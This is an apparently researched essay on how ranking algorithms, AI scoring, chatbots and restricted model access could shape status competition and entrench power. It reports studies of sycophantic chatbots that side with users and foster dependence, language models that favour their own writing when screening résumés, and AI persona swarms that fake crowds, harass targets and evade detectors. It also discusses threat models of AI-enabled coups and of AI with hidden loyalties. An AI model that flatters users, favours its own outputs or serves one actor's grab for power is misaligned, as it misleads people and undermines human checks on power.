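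Buying the new badge also moved a user's replies higher, which gave people a practical reason to pay even if the badge no longer impressed anybody, much as a court office was worth having for the income. European regulators later fined X, in part because they considered the paid badge deceptive.

### Experiments on what users believe

The largest early experiments on feeds found almost no political effect. Before the 2020 US election, Meta let academics switch some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues compared these users with people who kept the ranked feed. The study had about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. After three months, those with the chronological feed had spent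 much less time on the platforms and seen more political material, but their political attitudes were about the same.

Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its ranked feed around the election to reduce misinformation, so the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of the ranked one.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest another reason for the null result. Switching off an algorithm may do little if it has already changed whom people follow. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About a quarter of the participants had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm on.

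Among these people, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed came to see the criminal investigations into Trump as unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president and gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime. They did not become more Republican or more hostile to the other party. People who switched the algorithm off showed no significant change in any political attitude, as in the Meta study.

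The ranked feed contained more conservative posts, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues later found that these people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. Music Lab produced a similar lasting effect with downloads, but here the effect lasts because people chose to follow the accounts. The asymmetry could have another explanation, because people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways the researchers could not measure.

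A formula that rewards reactions could produce the conservative tilt without Musk or anyone else intending it. The experiment took place a year before he endorsed Trump, and earlier research had found that the algorithm favoured right-wing posts in 2016, under different owners.

To find out what a deliberate change can do, researchers have to make one themselves. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran such an experiment on X without the company's help in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, November 2025). They asked 1,256 users to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some people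 and added more of them for others.

People who saw less hostility felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate this with about three years of the usual change in American attitudes. But the estimates are imprecise, and the first could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Seeing more hostility also made people angrier and sadder while they used the feed, and seeing less had the opposite effect, but these effects had gone by the end of the study.

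About three quarters of the participants noticed no change in their experience of X, and the others guessed at changes that had not happened. The rearrangement also had no significant effect on how long people used X or how often they liked and shared posts. An owner could therefore probably shift users' feelings slightly without their knowledge and without losing much business. The effect of doing this for years is unknown. It might build up, or people might get used to the new feed.

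### How politicians, journalists and scientists adapt

Users are not an *elite* in the sense that matters to a ruler, but politicians, journalists and scientists may be. Gauthier and colleagues' data show how strongly ranking redistributes attention among people who compete for an audience. They collected the first hundred posts that participants saw, or would have seen, in each feed:

| Type of account | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed |
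|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 42% | 52% |
| News outlets | 27% | 11% |
| Political activists | 22% | 27% |
| Official accounts | 5% | 5% |
| Other | 5% | 5% |

A newspaper and an activist with the same number of followers could get very different audiences from the same platform, so each has a reason to learn what the ranking rewards. Mick uses an AI system to help him go through every release of X's code, and tells readers which habits now lower their scores. Courtiers at Versailles had less information to use when they tried to work out the king's moods.

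Politicians seem to respond to changes in ranking algorithms. In 2018 Facebook altered its ranking to favour posts that drew comments and reshares. Internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2021 show political parties in Europe complaining that the change rewarded attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. The party had an interest in blaming Facebook, but it complained privately to the company, and admitting to negative posts went against its wish to look constructive.

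In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (2022), Jeremy Frimer and colleagues used software to rate 1.3 million posts by members of Congress and found that incivility rose by 23% in a decade. Rude posts tended to get more likes and reposts, and members who got more approval for rudeness were ruder afterwards. Approval from followers and promotion by the algorithm are hard to separate in data like these, and American politics was also becoming angrier away from Twitter.

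The best evidence about journalists comes from inside newsrooms. For *The Traffic Factories* (2015), Caitlin Petre spent time at Gawker Media, an online publisher, and *The New York Times*. Gawker displayed the most-read stories on a large screen, and its writers became absorbed in the numbers. Editors at the *Times* restricted who could see such figures, partly because they worried that the figures would influence news judgement. An employer can therefore strengthen an outside ranking's influence on its staff or shield them from it.

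Scientists have a separate status system based on publications and citations, and online attention does not easily raise their standing in it. Trevor Branch and colleagues, all scientists with large Twitter followings, tested this in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (2024). They promoted 110 randomly chosen papers and compared them with others from the same journals and months. Immediately after a post, the promoted papers had 2.6 to 3.9 times as many downloads as the others. Three years later, they had 7% to 12% more citations, a difference that could be due to chance.

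Some scientists have also left. David Shiffman and Julia Wester surveyed about 800 people who used social media for science, and in 2025 reported that most found Twitter less useful than before and preferred the newer platform Bluesky. They recruited people who already knew both sites, so the survey can't measure how common this is, but it shows that a professional group can move its conversation to another platform when enough members switch together.

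### From attention to power

These experiments show that ranking changes what people see, sometimes changes whom they follow, and can shift their opinions by a few points. The studies of politicians also show that people who need an audience change their behaviour to get one. None of the experiments measured whether politicians, officials or editors became less willing to oppose the platform's owner, or a government allied with the owner. To secure anyone's power, the owner would also need to make those people compete in ways that left them weaker or more divided. Harsher posts alone don't establish that, since a politician who becomes famous by insulting rivals may end up with more followers and more money.

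A personal feed is also a poor substitute for a court ceremony, where all five governors see the same ranking at once. On X, each governor sees a different feed and can't tell where the others' posts appear in anyone else's feed. Hiding the ranking makes it less effective as an honour, because hidden promotion creates little *common knowledge* of rank until it shows up in public numbers, such as views or followers.

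Musk's own experience suggests that wide reach falls well short of control. In June 2025 he used his account, the most followed on X, to campaign against President Trump's tax and spending bill, and he later threatened to defeat the Republicans who supported it. Congress passed the bill within a month, and only five Republicans in the two chambers voted against it. Republican lawmakers had more to fear from Trump, who had his own platform and a stronger hold on the party's voters. Musk might have done better against a weaker opponent, but the lawmakers did not depend on him for their standing.

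## How AI systems could grant or simulate recognition

Ranking algorithms affect who gets seen, but other people still decide whom to admire. Other AI systems come closer to granting recognition themselves when they score work or job applicants, praise their users, or run accounts that look like human fans. A score can work like a medal if an employer or government publishes it and acts on it. Praise in a private chat is harder to turn into status because nobody else sees it.

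### Scoring work and job applicants

AI grading is cheap enough that a ruler could use it to rank every official in the country every day. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures each, then had three graduate students and ChatGPT grade every caption. The students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total, while ChatGPT cost $11.67, plus a day of programming.

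The experiment tested whether people work differently for an AI judge. About half of the workers expected a graduate student to judge them, and the rest expected ChatGPT. Each caption in the top 30% earned a dollar.

| | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
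| ChatGPT's score, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Students' score, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |
| Happiness at a high score, out of 5 | 4.41 | 4.09 |

The students gave slightly higher scores to people who expected ChatGPT to judge them, but only because those people wrote more and pasted more text. Among captions of the same length, both the students and ChatGPT preferred the work of people who expected a human judge.

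Pasting in AI-written text reduces the time and money that rivals spend on a status competition managed by a ruler. If the ruler's AI scores five governors' annual reports and each governor's own AI writes that governor's report, the contest would still rank the governors, but competing all year would no longer take much of their time or money.

An AI judge may also favour people who write with the same model. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several language models produce new versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. When the models then chose between their own versions and the human ones, most strongly preferred their own, even after the researchers allowed for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than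 equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. A company that sells both the AI judge and the writing tool could therefore give its customers an advantage without changing anyone's score.

Telling a model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. Only some models also preferred their own writing to another model's. The study tested GPT-4o and other models of its generation, so newer models may behave differently.

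People also present themselves differently when they expect an AI to judge them. Across twelve studies with 13,342 participants, *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that they described themselves as more analytical. In one study, people imagining a college application rated their approach to a task 6.00 out of 7 for analysis if they expected an AI assessor, and 5.59 if they expected a human. Nobody had told them what the AI rewarded, and they assumed it favored analysis over intuition. People may therefore adapt to a score even when they are wrong about how it works.

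AI judges might also weaken ties among colleagues, but this is still conjecture. Gausen, Mitra and Lindley (2024), in *A Framework for Exploring the Consequences of AI-Mediated Enterprise Knowledge Access*, warn that a workplace AI system might treat the number of documents someone has written as a measure of expertise, leading workers to write to suit the system. They also suggest that workers who get their answers from such a system may deal with each other less and find it harder to organise. That would weaken ties without any rivalry, but the paper only lists possible risks and does not test them.

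### Social credit in China

China does not give each citizen a national score, although many people abroad believe it does. Brookings, an American think tank, and MERICS, a German research institute, both reject the claim. MERICS's *China's social credit score* describes the real system as fragmented, barely digital and mostly concerned with businesses.

China's social credit system relies mainly on lists, according to the technology news site TechNode (2018). Blacklists punish people and companies for bad conduct, and "redlists" commend them for good conduct. The government publishes redlists on a national website, so a place on one is a form of recognition. Whether it raises anyone's status depends on how many people look at the list and care who is on it.

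Some Chinese cities score their residents. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford brief on research by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, counts 19 such cities out of about 330. The researchers studied one city of a million people, which they call Meritown. Under its 2019 rules, every adult starts with 1,000 points. There are 124 rules for gaining points and 265 for losing them, and the total puts each resident in one of eight levels, from AAA to D. Residents at the top get perks such as cheaper heating, while the police monitor those at the bottom. A resident who abuses a family member loses 50 points and can earn them back with 300 hours of volunteering.

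Meritown is a precedent for scoring conduct, but not really for having AI judge it. Banks and the traffic police supply some of the data, and local committee staff report everyday behaviour such as how people dispose of their rubbish.

The city watches its own employees most closely. They can lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to clients. They must also earn bonus points every year to stay eligible for promotion, and since 2020 they can do so only by volunteering. This is competition in a sense, and it takes up the time of people whose cooperation local leaders need. But residents seem to rise by collecting points rather than by overtaking others, so they have little reason to distrust each other.

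The scores discourage joint action more directly. Some offences are so severe that they lower a resident's level at once. A quarter of these are political, and two thirds of the political ones involve petitioning the local government, which is legal. A resident who might have joined a petition therefore has something to lose, even if they don't care about status.

MERICS (2023) reports that local pilot projects that used points to push people to do more than the law requires have since ended or become voluntary.

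### The Xuexi Qiangguo app

In January 2019, the Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department released Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app that resembled a contest. *The Platformization of Propaganda* (Liang, Chen and Zhao, 2021) reports that it had more than 180 million users by June 2020. Users registered under their real names and earned up to 59 points a day by reading articles, watching videos and taking quizzes, many of them about President Xi Jinping. The app ranked users nationally, and party members also belonged to study groups in which a low score could lead to punishment. Users could connect only with people whose phone number they had or whom they met in person, so they often knew the people who saw their scores.

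Some users told Hong Kong Free Press (2019) that they felt pressured to download the Xuexi Qiangguo app, and others hoped it would help their careers. When the app lowered the number of points available each day, many state employers kept their high targets, so their staff had to spend even more time on it, according to the encyclopedia article *Xuexi Qiangguo*.

Many users looked for ways to get the points without studying. Liang and colleagues found this in posts on the social network Weibo. In *Mao Zedong's 'little red book' gets modern twist with mobile app*, the reporter Jun Mai described cheating soon after the app's launch. Because Weibo is censored, its posts don't reliably show how common any attitude is, but people had no obvious reason to make up the tricks they described.

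The app shows that a state can put millions of people into a visible ranking and make them spend time on it. It is much weaker evidence that they wanted a high rank. Someone who cheats to satisfy a supervisor is avoiding a penalty, and colleagues who know how easy cheating is have little reason to admire a high score.

### Chatbots that flatter their users

In AI research, *sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all the posters to be in the wrong, but 11 leading AI models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

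The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised what they had done. Those who got support rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it. Because there was no neutral chatbot, some of the difference may come from criticism rather than flattery.

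Flattery can also change how people rate themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which short political conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain. The conversations also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the ones that challenged them were highly biased.

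According to Hedrih's (2026) summary of the research, the third experiment compared chatbots that gave facts with chatbots that only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main reason people became more certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. A chatbot's praise may therefore do more to bring people back than to convince them.

The longest of these experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting rise in self-regard. Of its 1,364 participants, some used no chatbot and the rest discussed personal problems with a chatbot 12 times over three weeks. Users of a flattering chatbot did not rate themselves any higher against the average person than users of a neutral one did. The boost may fade, or flattery about politics may affect people differently from flattery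 about their personal lives.

Users came to rely more on the flattering chatbot, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as close friends and family. In a separate test, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

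### Whether private praise satisfies the wish for status

If praise from a chatbot satisfies people's wish for status, it could weaken the competition that a ruler wants among the elite. Suppose the First Governor title is worth 100 to each of the five governors. Under the Tullock formula, each spends 16 on the contest. If the chatbot's praise cuts the title's value to 50, each spends only 8.

Private praise from an AI assistant could also strengthen the wish for public recognition. A governor whose assistant keeps calling him the most capable of five governors may be more insulted when the title goes to someone else. If all four losers hear the same praise from their assistants, the ruler has four governors who each believe they were unfairly denied the title.

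Ibrahim and colleagues found some support for both possibilities. In one of their studies, people who had just talked to a flattering chatbot felt less need to discuss the problem with a friend or relative, as if they had already received enough support. But over the three weeks, users of the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social contacts than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent about as much time with other people. This may be because a chatbot that always agrees makes other people seem disappointing.

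Neither result is specifically about status. People who want advice on a family quarrel are looking for comfort as well as esteem, and these experiments gave them no rank to compete for. A more direct test would be to flatter a randomly chosen group for a few weeks, then invite everyone to compete for a public title and compare how much the flattered and unflattered people spend. Lower spending by the flattered group would indicate that private praise substitutes for status, while higher spending would indicate that it makes people want status more.

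### Automated accounts that applaud or attack

Software can also imitate a crowd. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, remember past conversations, pursue a shared goal and adjust to how people respond, with little human supervision. Such accounts could like one another's posts to make an opinion look popular. They could also attack a politician or journalist in thousands of different voices until the target withdraws from public life.

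The parts of such a system exist, but *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds no proof yet that anyone has widely deployed fully autonomous swarms. It distinguishes these swarms from two older methods: simple bot networks and sets of invented personas that people still largely direct.

Researchers do not know how many AI personas escape detection. Schroeder and colleagues explain that detectors usually look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike. AI personas can use different slang, photographs and posting times, so this method should catch fewer of them. If investigators expose few swarms, that may be because few exist or because they are well hidden.

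Earlier influence campaigns run by human operators often reached the wrong people. When Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to influence Americans on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. A simulated audience for one official would avoid this problem because it would need to fool only the official, and perhaps the few colleagues who check the official's follower count. A few hundred convincing accounts might be enough.

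Invented followers could also help a newcomer gain real ones, because people often choose what already looks popular, as the experiments with songs and Kickstarter projects showed. The real followers would give the newcomer standing independent of the grantor, which the grantor might not want.

Once people know that audiences can be fake, they may doubt real ones. Schroeder and colleagues expect that some people will falsely accuse others of being bots. A ruler could similarly discredit a governor who is truly popular at home by suggesting that the governor's supporters are fake. Schroeder and colleagues also expect users and ranking algorithms to rely more on signals such as verification badges, follower counts and existing fame. Whoever certifies which people and audiences are real would then have more power to grant recognition.

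### Why unseen or automated praise may confer little

A private compliment changes what its recipient believes, but not how other people treat them. If each of the five governors has an assistant that calls them the greatest governor in history, their seating order at the assembly stays the same. Once everyone knows that assistants say this to everyone, a governor who repeats the compliment in public will only look foolish.

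People value praise from a machine less than praise from a person. Workers studied by Almog and colleagues were less happy about a high score from ChatGPT than about one from a person, though they still rated their happiness with it at 4.09 out of 5. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, people wanted recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from AI. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reviews psychological research and finds that praise helps only when people think they deserve it. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), eleven computer science students doubted that an AI tutor could offer real care or connection. One objected to a tutor writing "haha" when it was not laughing. Some of the students still found the AI's feedback motivating.

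But praise can affect people even when they discount its source. Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people advice written by an AI system and told some of them that a person had written it. Those people trusted the advice more, but flattery made both groups more convinced that they were in the right, by about the same amount. Labelling a compliment as AI-written may therefore make it less of an honour without removing its influence.

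The objection also does not apply to a public score that people trust. A chess rating comes from a formula, and players respect it because it is visible, is hard to fake and predicts who will win. An AI-generated ranking of scientists or officials could gain the same respect if employers and colleagues used it and knew that others did too. The score would not need to come from a person, because people would supply the deference. It would need to stay credible, though, and the cheating on Xuexi Qiangguo suggests that a score can lose credibility quickly when people find shortcuts.

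A hidden audience might avoid the objection in another way, by letting people believe that real admirers were watching. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026) tested something close to this with students learning to program. All of them received the same kind of feedback, but some were told it came from a human and others that it came from AI. Students who were told it came from a human and believed it did best. Those who were told this but didn't believe it did worst, and they made up 46% of the group.

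The risk of disbelief can cancel the benefit of the lie. If a person who believes in the audience works harder by g, and one who sees through it works less hard by l, the deception pays only when the share who see through it is below

g/(g + l).

When g and l are equal, the deception fails if half the people see through it, so at 46% almost none of the gain is left. The experiment was small and exploratory, and the students who believed the label may have differed in other ways from those who did not. AI personas might also be more convincing than a label on feedback. But the students had only one claim to doubt, while an official with a simulated following would have years to notice that the followers never attend meetings.

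### A separate contest for everyone

A single contest has few winners and many resentful losers. Some people have imagined that AI could solve this by giving each person their own contest, with goals, rivals and admirers chosen to suit them. One governor might win fame as a poet and another as a military historian. Nobody seems to have built such a system for an elite. Xuexi Qiangguo did the opposite, showing every user the same page and ranking them all on the same points. Video games are a partial precedent because they match players with opponents of similar skill.

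The Tullock model suggests why a ruler might like to use simulated rivals. Five governors who compete for one title worth 100 spend 80 in total, and each gains 4 on average. Suppose each governor instead competes against one simulated rival for a private title that they also value at 100. If the rival appears to spend y, a governor does best by spending 10√y − y. The ruler can maximize this spending by setting y to 25, in which case the governor also spends 25. The five governors then spend 125 in total, over 50% more than in the shared contest. They give up more resources but are happier with the arrangement, because each wins half the time and gains 25 on average.

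The calculation assumes that a private title is worth as much as a public one, which is the hardest condition to meet. A title has value only if people honour it, and people can admire only so many others. If each of a million citizens can seriously admire ten people, the average citizen can have only ten serious admirers, however many contests there are. Separate contests could spread admiration more evenly than one national contest does, but any additional admirers would have to be simulated.

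The system would also need information about what each person wants to be good at and how hard to make each contest. This may be the easiest requirement to meet, because people already tell chatbots a great deal about themselves, and newer chatbots store it between conversations. The system would have to adjust the difficulty constantly, since a contest requires no effort from someone who always wins it, and people who always lose have a reason to quit.

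Separate contests would give the governors no new reason to distrust each other, because they would never lose to each other. The ruler would then have to rely on exhausting them or keeping them content, but would avoid creating four disappointed governors for every winner.

An AI system that let everyone win a title in a separate contest would, above all, have to keep the winners from learning about each other's titles, which would lose their value once people knew that everyone had one. The system could hide this from strangers who live far apart and never discuss their achievements. But governors, generals and ministers would be among the hardest people to keep in separate contests, because they talk to one another as part of their jobs.

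## Whether AI-run status competition could entrench power without coercion

Ministers and generals talk to one another too much for a ruler to keep each of them in a private contest. A ruler could instead use AI to run one large contest more skilfully than any king did. The argument that this might entrench the ruler has five steps:

1. One actor controls much of the recognition that the elite want.
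2. AI lets that actor tailor recognition to thousands of people at once.
3. Members of the elite compete for it and do not combine against the actor.
4. Courts, legislatures, company boards and newsrooms become less willing or able to check the actor.
5. The actor's position becomes hard to reverse.

The actor could be a head of government, the owner of a large platform or the leadership of an AI company. Only the head of government normally commands police and soldiers.

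### How much recognition one actor could control

A head of government already hands out appointments, honours and invitations. In a one-party state, the ruling party may also control promotion, the press and the universities. In a democracy, much of the elite has standing that doesn't depend on the government, because judges care what other lawyers think of them, scientists care what other scientists think, and legislators need voters. AI would change this only if people in those professions began to defer to a government-run ranking.

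A platform's owner can decide who gets noticed on it, but rival platforms limit how much power this gives the owner. For example, scientists who found Twitter less useful could move to Bluesky together. A politician cannot leave as easily while voters stay, so the owner probably has the most power over people who need a mass audience.

An AI company can influence who looks like an expert, because its assistant may name one economist rather than another when people ask for advice. But a user who distrusts the answer can ask a competitor's assistant. The company has more control over who may use its strongest models, since anyone who wants a particular model has to deal with its owner.

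Competition among these companies would protect the elite less if the companies were also competing for a government's favour. The heads of platforms and AI companies are members of the elite too. A government that made them compete for contracts and permissions might gain influence over their ranking systems without owning the companies.

### What AI could add to a ruler's attention

The number of possible rivalries grows faster than the number of officials. Five governors form 10 pairs, while 1,000 officials form 499,500. A ruler who gave each pair ten minutes a year would need less than two hours for the governors but about 83,000 hours for the officials, or nine and a half years of work around the clock. Most of those officials never meet, but even if only one pair in a hundred mattered, the ruler would need 16 hours a week.

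The best reason to think AI could succeed where kings failed is that software might supply most of the skill needed to manipulate people through status competition. If it can, Duindam's objection that such manipulation needs "mastermind-kings" has less force.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that helps to show what those kings lacked. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, along with *requisite variety*, which means enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The paper is about how people could lose control as AI spreads, but its terms also apply to a ruler.

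Suppose two of the five governors settle an old quarrel. The ruler has to learn of it, identify which of them would abandon the other for an honour, and grant that honour before they recruit a third. Louis XIV depended on what ministers and courtiers told him. Chin and colleagues list distorted, coarse and late information among the causes of failed sensing, and badly timed action among the causes of failed intervention. An AI system that read official correspondence and public posts every hour could reduce all of these problems.

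Each actor would have different information. A government has personnel files and tax records, and a platform's owner can see who follows and unfollows whom. An AI company may have records of conversations in which officials describe their ambitions and grudges. Using those records to manipulate customers would be a serious breach of trust, and customers who found out could switch to a competitor.

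The system could also outlast the ruler who built it. A king's understanding of his courtiers dies with him, but an heir with no talent for intrigue could inherit the software and its records. The heir would then depend on the people who maintained it, and they might use it to promote their friends, as some TikTok employees did with "heating", the company's practice of manually boosting selected videos.

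An AI system could give people more attention, but that would not create more first places, and private praise from a machine confers little rank. The system could still match prizes to what each person wants, for example by working out that one general wants a seat on a commission and another wants a bridge named after him.

The elite would have AI too. A governor might use an assistant to discover that the ruler honours a neighbouring governor whenever the two governors start meeting. If both sides use equally good systems, the ruler's advantage would be having more information. The ruler's own assistant might also give flattering answers, which could leave the ruler knowing less than a king with one honest minister.

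### Whether the elite would stay divided

Members of an elite want money, safety and particular policies as well as rank. In the earlier revolt calculation, a title worth 10 raised the chance of success a governor needed to justify rebelling from 0.6 to 0.8. If new taxes then raised the gain from a successful revolt from 20 to 40, that threshold would fall to about 0.57. An actor who relies on honours therefore has to leave the elite's main material interests alone or compensate them for the damage. A platform's owner would struggle to do either, because other people decide the taxes and policies that the elite care about most.

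Every contest also produces losers. AI might help the ruler by identifying which losers are most likely to organise and suggesting a consolation prize for each. But if governors learned that the prizes went to whoever looked most dangerous, they would have a reason to look dangerous, which is the behaviour the contest was supposed to prevent.

A harder problem for the argument is that force backed the honours in nearly every well-documented political case, so these cases can't show that recognition works without it. The shoguns held the lords' families hostage, Louis XIV had a large army, and users of Xuexi Qiangguo could face punishment for low scores. A platform owner comes closer to testing recognition alone, and Musk's enormous audience did not stop Republicans in Congress from passing a bill he opposed.

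It is also unclear when taking away a favour becomes coercion. A governor who has never had an AI adviser loses only an opportunity if the ruler refuses to supply one. But if the ruler does supply one, and ten years later it runs the province's hospitals and payroll, a hint that the ruler might switch it off would effectively be a threat. This kind of control could therefore begin with little coercion and come to depend on coercion as people grew more reliant on the ruler's favours.

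### When a ruler no longer needs the elite

AI might instead make status competition pointless, because rulers would no longer need the people who compete. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve human interests largely because they depend on people for taxes, administration and defence. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse orders. AI officials, if the state can control them, would not refuse on grounds of conscience or build their own power bases.

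Suppose each governor's troops in the invented kingdom have a strength of 1, and a revolt succeeds if its troops are stronger than the ruler's guard. Loyal governors keep their troops at home. The table shows what happens as the ruler adds autonomous weapons to the guard.

| Strength of the guard | Governors needed for a successful revolt | Governors the ruler must keep loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
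| 3.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Even 5 are too few | 0 |

A single First Governor title is most useful when the ruler's strength is 4.5, because one contented governor is then enough to make revolt hopeless, however angry the other four are. With slightly more weapons, the ruler doesn't need the title unless the governors have other leverage, such as control of tax collection.

An intermediate stage might resemble a *rentier state*, which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. According to Kulveit and colleagues, these states can ignore much of the public while using their wealth to keep the military and social elites loyal. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same for as long as it needed human officers.

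The two arguments predict different behaviour. If AI mainly relieves a ruler's limited attention, then as the technology improves, rulers should rank more people, seek the loyalty of officials further down the hierarchy and tailor prizes more closely to each person. Mediocre rulers should become almost as good at managing status competition as gifted ones. If AI mainly replaces people, rulers should court fewer of them, first dropping those whose work machines can do, and should be able to dismiss ministers with less fear of a coup. They would still court the people who control the AI systems, the data centres and the electricity supply.

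Both could happen in turn, because a system might learn to judge people's ambitions long before machines can replace an army. The length of that interval would depend on the pace of AI progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume this progress is uninterrupted. Status competition might last only a few years if progress continued, but it might last for generations if progress stalled after AI could manage an elite and before it could replace one.

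### How the threat differs from coups and gradual disempowerment

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that people who seize power have always needed others to help them, or at least to stand aside. Advanced AI could remove that check by doing the work of soldiers and officials. The report describes three dangers: AI systems that obey one leader, systems with loyalties that their developers have hidden, and a small group with exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Such a coup would be easier against a divided elite but might succeed even against a united one.

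Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it. Companies and governments hand work to AI because it is cheaper or because their competitors have done so, and people lose influence as institutions stop depending on them. Taxing AI companies and distributing the money might not solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then have less economic influence over the state, while the state would gain influence over them. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) likewise class the concentration of power as a systemic risk, which can arise without anyone intending it.

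The argument about status competition assumes that human cooperation still matters. The ruler needs people to keep working for the regime but has to stop them from working together against it. This requires AI that understands people, but not AI that can replace them, so the threat could arrive earlier and with less capable systems. The ruler's power would also be less secure, because the elite could still remove the ruler if they managed to unite.

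Competition for status could also speed up the other two processes. An official who wants to impress the ruler might volunteer to replace a department's staff with AI. Other officials would feel pressure to match the offer, and each replacement would leave fewer people whose refusal could stop the government. In this competition, the elite would use up their bargaining power instead of their money. This is conjecture, but it requires only ambitious officials and a ruler who likes automation.

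### Access to restricted models as a favour

Some AI companies offer their most capable models only to selected organisations. This access resembles a place at court more than a medal because it is scarce, useful and easy to withdraw, and part of its value can depend on competitors not having it.

On 7 April 2026, for example, Anthropic offered a preview of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a small group of organisations called Project Glasswing. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on the initial list. A few days later, according to *Release tension* (2026), the board of an Asian lender summoned its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access too.

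Organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic. By early June the company had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI was also vetting researchers and organisations, and giving those it approved a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. For a short time, the leadership of each company came close to being the only group that could grant something powerful institutions badly wanted.

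The US government soon took over some of that role. An executive order of 2 June encouraged developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that the order did not require this and expressly disclaimed any licensing system. But ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its new Mythos 5 on national security grounds. Two weeks after that, it partly lifted the suspension and restored access for more than 100 organisations, many of them Fortune 500 companies, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that Fable 5, the version Anthropic had built for the general public, was still restricted at that point.

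On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to organisations the government had vetted. The company said this should not become the long-term default, according to the risk analysts RANE (2026). In July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was dictating which companies got the newest models, but a White House official denied that it approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

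The administration reportedly completed a framework for reviewing models in August but had still not made it public in the autumn. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says trusted-partner status may be one of the most sought-after things in corporate America.

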